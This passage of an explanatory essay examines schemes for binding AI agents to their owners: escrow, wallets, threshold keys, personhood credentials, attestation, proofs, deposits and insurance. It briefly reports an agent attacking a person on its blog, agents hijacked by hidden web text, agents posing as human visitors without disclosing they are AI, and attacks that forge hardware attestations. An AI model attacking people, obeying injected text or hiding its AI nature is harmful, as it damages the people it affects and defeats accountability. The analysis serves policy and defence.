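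The first problem is less serious than it sounds, because a marketplace can require sellers to give their names. It could then tell Chen or the police who Lin was. But it would also hold thousands of sellers' names, which it could misuse or thieves could steal. A marketplace that asked only for proof of age would have no names to give anyone.

A wallet may also allow tracking that its user doesn't notice. EU law forbids credential issuers, including governments, from getting data that lets them track a person's use of the wallet unless the person agrees. The current technical design doesn't fully enforce this, as He and colleagues point out. Two of its credential formats contain a signature that stays the same every time the user presents the credential. If a website passed that signature to the issuer, the issuer could recognise it and learn that Lin had visited.

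The reasoning is sound, though the builders of a rival system have an interest in finding such faults. If the issuer gave each user a batch of single-use credentials, websites couldn't match signatures among themselves, but the issuer still could by keeping a list of every signature it had made.

### Sharing the power to trace

Threshold cryptography could make improper tracing harder than in the Chinese system. The scheme encrypts Lin's name and divides the power to decrypt it among several parties. At least a set number of them must work together to decrypt the name.

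The simplest method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws this line:

y = 7 + 3x

It gives a court the point (1, 10), a privacy regulator the point (2, 13) and the police the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One party alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require k parties instead of two, the computer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

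y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here, s is the secret, and k points are just enough to determine the curve. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Some also let the parties decrypt a name jointly without assembling the key in one place, so they must cooperate again for each trace. In the Chinese system, by contrast, anyone with a copy of both databases can identify everyone.

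He and colleagues accept that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better than theirs. They didn't use one because the ministry's identity service already gave organisations reference numbers in place of names, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding that service. They also cite the work of managing keys across institutions for a whole country. If too many parties are unavailable or lose their keys, even a lawful trace fails. Raising k makes abuse harder, but it also lets fewer parties block a legitimate investigation.

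They add that the state would probably choose the parties anyway. If the government could give orders to all of them, the mathematics would protect Lin little better than two obedient agencies would. It offers more protection only if enough of the parties are bodies that can refuse, such as an independent court or a privacy regulator that the police don't control.

### Proving that there is a person

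Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper, hide the name from everyone. They would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, checks that each applicant is a person and gives them only one credential. Issuers can check that applicants are people in different ways, and some may not need biometric data.

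When Lin visits a website, her device proves that it holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself. This is possible through a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In one common design, the device also computes a pseudonym from a secret number and the website's name:

pseudonym = F(Lin's secret, website's name)

The function F always gives the same result for the same website, so the website can recognise Lin when she returns. Another website gets a different result and can't link the two pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues want the pseudonyms to stay unlinkable even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

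The credential can cover agents if its holder delegates to them. World, a company that scans people's irises to check that nobody signs up twice, released tools in 2026 that let an agent show a unique human is behind it.

This would solve the marketplace's problem with banned sellers. If the marketplace required a personhood credential from every agent, all of Lin's agents would have the same pseudonym there, and blocking it would keep them all out. She could come back only with someone else's credential or one from another issuer that the marketplace accepted. But Chen would be worse off than under the Chinese system, because no police force or court could get Lin's name from the credential. He would have to rely on other evidence, such as a bank account or a delivery address.

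### Comparing the four designs

| Design | Who can trace the owner | Who could abuse the power | What a harmed party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agency escrow | An authority that can compel both agencies | The state, or anyone who obtains both databases | Ask the police or a court to start a trace |
| User-held wallet | Any service to which the user gave a name; perhaps an issuer and a service together | Services that demand too much information; issuers that track users | Seek the name from the service, if it has one |
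| Threshold escrow | Any group of key holders that is large enough | Key holders who collude or take the same orders | Ask the authorities to bring a case to the key holders |
| Personhood credential | Nobody, if it works as designed | An issuer that excludes people or creates credentials for people who don't exist | Ask the service to block the pseudonym |

He and colleagues suggest escrow if the main danger to the user comes from companies, because it keeps names away from companies altogether, and a wallet if it comes from the state. They would also weigh the legal stakes, and they would rule out escrow wherever courts can't restrain the people who do the tracing.

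People in the same country fear different things. The drug company employee might be safe with escrow, while someone reporting police corruption in the same city would not be, so a single compulsory scheme would suit one of them badly. Matching the design to what an agent is doing would probably work better. A discussion forum mostly needs to keep out people it has already banned, and a personhood credential would be enough for that. The case for escrow is stronger for a service through which agents borrow money or sign contracts, because someone may later need to sue.

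He and colleagues defend escrow with the broader claim that accountability has legal force only when there is a reliable path to a legal person. That is largely true of lawsuits and prosecutions, but many victims mainly want their money back. Card networks refund people without finding the thief, and a marketplace could hold a deposit from each anonymous seller and pay Chen out of it. A deposit wouldn't have helped Scott Shambaugh, who wanted to know who was behind the agent that attacked him on its blog. Under escrow he might have learned the name if the operator had bound the agent and an authority had agreed that the attack justified a trace.

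He would have had little chance if the agent's owner had been in another country. He and colleagues note that no agreements exist for recognising agents' identities across borders. They argue that a country with strong courts should refuse trace requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the first country's legal standards. They predict that dealings between agents will also divide between countries with strong courts and countries without them.

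## How owners escape binding, and what agents change

Owners have escaped the schemes for cars, domain names, phones, software, email and calls by the same six routes, though in very different proportions. The table gives the main form of each. It omits the schemes built for agents, which are too new to have much of a record.

| Scheme | Not taking part | False records | Straw holders | Intermediaries | Stolen or copied credentials | Lax issuers |
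|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number plates | Plates that cameras can't read | Invented details on Texas tags | Shell companies in Montana | Minor, since keepers must name the driver | Cloned plates | Plate suppliers, car dealers |
| Domain names | Minor | Very common | Seldom needed | Privacy and proxy services | Hacked websites | Registrars that didn't check |
| Phone numbers | Foreign SIM cards | Easy in Mexico's first register | Lines registered for someone else | Vendors of verification codes | Chips in a stranger's name | Some phone shops |
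| Signed software | Unsigned programs, which trigger a warning | Fabricated identities | Shell companies | Signing services | Developers' stolen keys | Authorities that reissued certificates to abusers |
| Email | Staying below the bulk threshold | No names to falsify | Not needed | Ordinary email services | Hacked accounts | No issuer |
| Phone calls | Unsigned calls over old circuits | Deficient database entries | Affiliates of struck-off carriers | Resellers | Innocent people's numbers | Carriers that gave undeserved A's |

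Stolen or copied credentials appear in every row, and careless issuers in every row that has an issuer. False records, by contrast, work only while nobody checks them. NORC saw little need for identity theft in domain registration when registrants could enter any name. Once Mexico compared phone customers' details with state records, anyone who wanted to hide had to use someone else's real identity.

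DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes websites that sell ready-made accounts. One sells TikTok accounts labelled as real-name verified, which DomainTools takes to mean they have passed China's national identity check. Another charges £5 to €300 for Google Ads agency accounts, which attract less suspicion than new accounts.

Some countermeasures did make abuse harder or more expensive. After Denmark introduced identity checks, the number of suspected scam shops fell from about 3,000 to 50. A verification code costs nearly 50 times as much with a Japanese number as with a British one. Other measures mostly left abusers a way around them. Russia's ban took Russian numbers off the market, but vendors kept selling foreign ones. Abusive commenters in South Korea could switch to Facebook, and spammers responded to email authentication by authenticating their mail.

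The difference seems to depend on what the abuser can switch to. For most fake accounts, a British phone number works as well as a Russian one. But a scammer who wants to exploit shoppers' trust in .dk addresses gains less from a .com address, and an uninsured driver can only drive on roads the police patrol.

### Copies and crowds

An operator can copy an agent's program, instructions and keys together in seconds and for almost nothing, whereas someone who clones a number plate still needs a car to put it on. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies could present one credential to swing a vote or inflate a reputation score. If a website counts each credential only once, the operator needs many different credentials, so the website's protection depends on how many one person can get.

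In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not limit how many agents one person could register. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that a simple program could have registered millions more. Wiz also found an exposed database with every agent's keys, which Moltbook secured within hours of hearing about it. Until then, anyone who found the keys could post as any agent, so even a perfect record of who owned each agent would not have shown who was behind a particular post. Humans could also pose as agents, and Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to tell whether a human or an agent had written a post.

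A fingerprint of the model can't distinguish copies either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying agents partly by a hash of their model, but two agents from the same release have the same hash. The researchers prove that an attacker can't impersonate a registered agent without its private key. Their proof doesn't cover an attacker who registers thousands of valid identities of his own, and only the cost of registration limits how many he can register.

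Self-hosting removes another check. When a company like Anthropic runs a model, it can keep logs, hold the keys and cut off a customer's access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can run it without such a company.

### Agents that look like their users

Many agents never present a credential of their own. Loosemore points out in *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, that an agent working in its user's own browser may send a website the same cookies, account details and device signals as the user would. A valid login then shows that somebody controls the account, but not whether a person took a given action.

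*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that only seven published a stable name and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six agents used browser names and addresses that made them resemble human visitors. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

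Websites can also look for signs of an agent in a visitor's behavior. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

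Part of the problem is that many detectors sort visitors into two groups, humans and bots. In tests for *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two detectors of this kind mistook 34.5% and 39.1% of agents for humans. Adding a third category for agents eliminated the errors. But the detectors relied on a side effect of the software that controls the browser, and agents that control the browser differently might not produce the same signal.

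Even perfect detection would not bind an agent to anyone. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines network, browser and behavioural evidence to tell web agents apart. This identifies the product, which thousands of people may be using, but not which of them sent the agent.

Refusing every agent without a credential can make agents harder to trace. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees who use agents for legitimate work but lack company credentials for them. When the company's systems block these agents, the employees move them to channels that the company doesn't log. Strict rules also favour organisations that can afford to manage credentials, whether or not their agents behave better.

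### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

An agent can also cause harm when its owner isn't trying to escape binding. If hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent, its credential stays valid and its signatures still pass verification. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent that runs a tampered model. An investigator who follows the credential then reaches an honest owner.

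A dishonest owner can falsely claim that someone hijacked the agent. The credential can't show whether this is true, but a trustworthy log of what the agent read and what its owner told it might. If the owner simply gave the agent poor instructions, binding has identified the responsible person, and the law has to decide how much that person should pay.

### When a $50 identity pays for itself

Suppose that a person lends their identity to a stranger for $50, and the stranger binds agents to it. If F is the price of the identity and n is the number of agents it covers, the identity adds F/n to the cost of each one:

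$50 / 1,000 agents = $0.05 per agent

$50 / 10 agents = $5.00 per agent

Whether the abuse pays also depends on how much each agent earns before somebody revokes its credential:

profit per agent = g × T − F/n − c − q × D

Here g is the gain per hour, T is the number of hours before revocation, and c is the cost of running the agent. D is a deposit for each agent, and q is the chance of losing it. Suppose that an agent earns 10 cents an hour from fake reviews and costs 20 cents to run in total. These figures are invented, but they show how the measures interact:

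| Situation | Gain before revocation | Identity cost | Expected loss of deposit | Profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, revoked after 24 hours | $2.40 | $0.05 | $0 | $2.15 |
| 10 agents, revoked after 24 hours | $2.40 | $5.00 | $0 | −$2.80 |
| 1,000 agents, revoked after 1 hour | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0 | −$0.15 |
| 1,000 agents, revoked after 24 hours, $5 deposit with a 50% chance of loss | $2.40 | $0.05 | $2.50 | −$0.35 |

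In the first row, the stranger makes $2,150 from a $50 identity. If the identity is revoked after 24 hours, a cap of 22 agents per identity would be enough to make the scheme lose money. Without a cap, the identity would have to be revoked within two and a half hours for the scheme to lose money.

A cap alone is not enough if revocation is slow, because ten agents on one identity earn back its price after 52 hours. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In that time, a single agent earning 10 cents an hour would make about $173, enough to pay for its own identity. Faster revocation therefore depends mostly on faster detection.

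The cap also has to count every agent a person has bound over some period, not just those running now. Otherwise the stranger can replace each revoked agent with a new one without needing another identity. Revocation has the same weakness if it applies to only one agent, as when a marketplace blocks a seller's agent in the Chinese two-agency system.

These measures do little about a single very profitable act. An agent that can borrow $500 and move the money within minutes more than covers the cost of a $50 identity, even if the cap is one. The lender needs a stricter check or a smaller loan.

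Caps can also burden honest users. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 machine identities for every human one in companies' systems, so a limit of ten per person would be too low for many companies. Exempting companies would let owners avoid the cap through straw companies. Requiring a deposit for each agent removes the need to choose a limit. At $5 per agent, a company could have 1,000 agents by putting up $5,000, which would cost an honest company $250 a year at 5% interest. A single deposit of $500 per owner would be a much weaker deterrent, because an owner with 1,000 agents would be putting up only 50 cents for each.

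Large deposits keep out hobbyists, and they may also give operators less reason to stay honest. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of markets where agents can shed a bad reputation, raises the possibility that this happens when tying up the money costs more than honest work earns. The study leaves the question of how large a deposit would have this effect to future research.

### Keys that stay in the hardware

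Caps and deposits limit how many credentials a person can get, but they don't stop an operator from copying a credential onto another machine. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to tie credentials to hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents keys that a computer's security hardware never releases, so an agent copied to another machine would lack the key. The design has no working version yet.

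A more ambitious approach uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can prove to a website which program is running there, a process called remote attestation. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor loads the agent's program into the protected area and computes its hash.
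2. The program creates a pair of keys there and keeps the private one inside.
3. The processor signs the hash and the public key, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The website checks the signature and compares the hash with those of programs it accepts.
5. The agent signs its requests with the private key, so the website knows that they come from the program it has just checked.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the result as proof that a machine the website can't inspect is running the expected program and not a modified one. This would make it harder to attach a well-behaved agent's ID to a different agent.

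The hash is useful only if the website knows what the program does, but many operators want to keep their code secret. One solution, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), is to link an audit to the hash of the code that the auditor inspected. The website can then rely on the audit without seeing the code.

Attestation does not limit how many agents someone runs. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can start the same approved program on many machines, each with its own valid attestation. Attestation also does not protect an agent from being hijacked by hidden text, because a hijacked agent is still running the approved program.

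Hardware attestation is weakest on machines that the operator owns. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets with a device placed between a computer's memory and its socket. The attacks require physical access to the machine, so guarded data centres are better protected, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). An operator who wants to fake an attestation at home already has that access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's security technology, says the technology is not designed to resist physical attacks.

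Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it could forge attestations that appear to come from up-to-date hardware.

Hardware attestation therefore suits large hosting companies best. They can guard their machines, and a court can usually find them anyway. Attestation adds less against an anonymous owner with a computer at home. It may also make honest users easier to track because, as *Agent Authenticator* acknowledges, websites can link attestations from the same hardware.

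### Proving which program ran

Cryptographic proofs offer similar assurance without relying on a chip maker. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that treats the agent's program as its identity. The agent first proves that the operator's face matches a stored template, then that the agent's own settings match a version registered on a blockchain. After each step of a task, it proves that it ran the registered program. Each new proof also confirms the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder steps unnoticed.

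On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce and less than a tenth of a second to check. The two opening checks and a three-step task together took nearly three minutes. That delay might be acceptable for signing a contract, but not for searching an online shop.

Lin and colleagues want a fresh face check before sensitive operations, whereas the Chinese system scans a person's face only once. Repeated checks could make straw identities harder to use, because the straw holder would have to keep turning up. But the proof covers only the comparison of two sets of facial measurements, so someone who controls the computer might be able to supply false images.

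The prototype's proof also leaves out the language model, which runs on another company's server. It shows that a reply came from that server and that the agent processed it correctly, but not how the model produced it. Proving the model's calculations has been much slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's lighter method takes milliseconds but produces larger proofs.

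Full proofs are also getting faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter and token (a short piece of text) that are 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's. Some of the improvement comes from a faster graphics card, and unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't hide the model's parameters. At the reported rates, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 15 to 24 seconds. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents a design for commercial model services that would keep the parameters secret.

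Faster proofs would not solve the copying problem, because two copies of the same program can both produce valid proofs. A proof shows which program ran, which could help a website require agents that keep logs or respect spending limits. Linking an agent to a person still depends on whoever checked that person's identity.

### Does a victim need a name?

He and his colleagues rule out the alternatives to support their claim that only a path to a legal person carries legal force. Monitoring can record everything an anonymous agent does and still leave its victim with nobody to sue. A bad reputation may warn future customers, but it doesn't compensate people already harmed. Preventive limits stop some harm but never all of it, so some people will still need a remedy.

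He and his colleagues accept that a trace may lead only to a straw holder. Even the right person may have no money, live abroad, or owe too little to justify a lawsuit. A name is therefore often not enough, and a victim who mainly wants compensation may not always need one.

British victims of hit-and-run drivers can claim from the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau even if the police never find the driver. As with card refunds, many honest participants share the cost of harm done by people nobody can identify.

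A deposit puts the cost on the operator instead. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which the company that provides an agent makes specific promises and sets money aside before anyone uses it. It might promise that the agent will not delete files without permission, send data to unapproved recipients, or pay more than a fixed amount. The claim process has four main steps:

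1. Software records what the agent does, and the provider puts hashes of the records on a blockchain so that later changes will show.
2. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts up a bond, which presumably discourages frivolous claims.
3. The provider sends the records to a verifier, who compares them with the hashes and checks whether the agent broke the promise.
4. If it did, the system pays the user from the provider's reserve.

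The user doesn't need to know who owns the provider. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) is another proposal to back agents' actions with a bond.

Such schemes cover only the promises a provider has made, and they pay only while the reserve lasts. If 1,000 agents with $5 deposits each cheat one customer out of $20, the deposits cover a quarter of the losses. The records also come from the provider's side, and although hashes reveal later changes to a record, they can't show that it was complete to begin with. These schemes serve the agent's users, but many victims, such as Scott Shambaugh, aren't among them.

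Conventional liability insurance could compensate strangers whom an agent harms, as car insurance does for people a driver injures. The insurer would probably want to know whom it was insuring, so it would still hold a name, but the victim would not need that name to get paid. Insurers would also have a stronger reason to check identities than certificate authorities do, because an insurer that accepts a bad customer has to pay the resulting claims.

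Limits on the action itself don't require a name or a credential. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. A bank could delay a large first payment to a new recipient whether a human or an agent requested it. These limits also help when an attacker has hijacked an honest person's agent, where knowing the owner's name does little to help the victim.

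They work best for actions that a service can delay or reverse. Loosemore doesn't know whether methods from payments will carry over to benefits, health, housing or complaints. In one Dutch municipality he mentions, objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Those objections came from people using AI, and many may have been justified, so limiting the number of objections could have cost residents money. An attack on someone's character is even harder to undo, because people who read a post can still remember it after it is deleted.

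The argument by He and colleagues is therefore too broad if a remedy means getting money back. Deposits, insurance and reversible transactions can often do that faster than a lawsuit. The argument is much stronger for harms that exceed the deposit or involve no transaction, and for victims who want an apology, a court order or a prosecution. For example, a stalker can treat the loss of a $5 deposit for each agent as a fee.

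### What standards can do without a court

A website that follows a technical standard can refuse an agent, and an issuer can revoke the agent's credential. A marketplace can keep an operator's deposit if the operator agreed to the terms beforehand. All three can happen within minutes and without anyone learning the operator's name. They also work across borders, since a Danish website can turn away an agent wherever its operator lives.

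But refusal works only on the services that use it, and a marketplace can keep only the money it already holds. Only a court, or a regulator with legal powers, can compel a hosting company to disclose a customer's name, fine or imprison someone, or seize money and equipment that the person never put up as a deposit.

Technical standards and courts can support each other. A signed request saved by a website could help a judge decide whether to order a disclosure. An honest operator may also need a court if an issuer wrongly revokes its credentials or a marketplace wrongly keeps its deposit.
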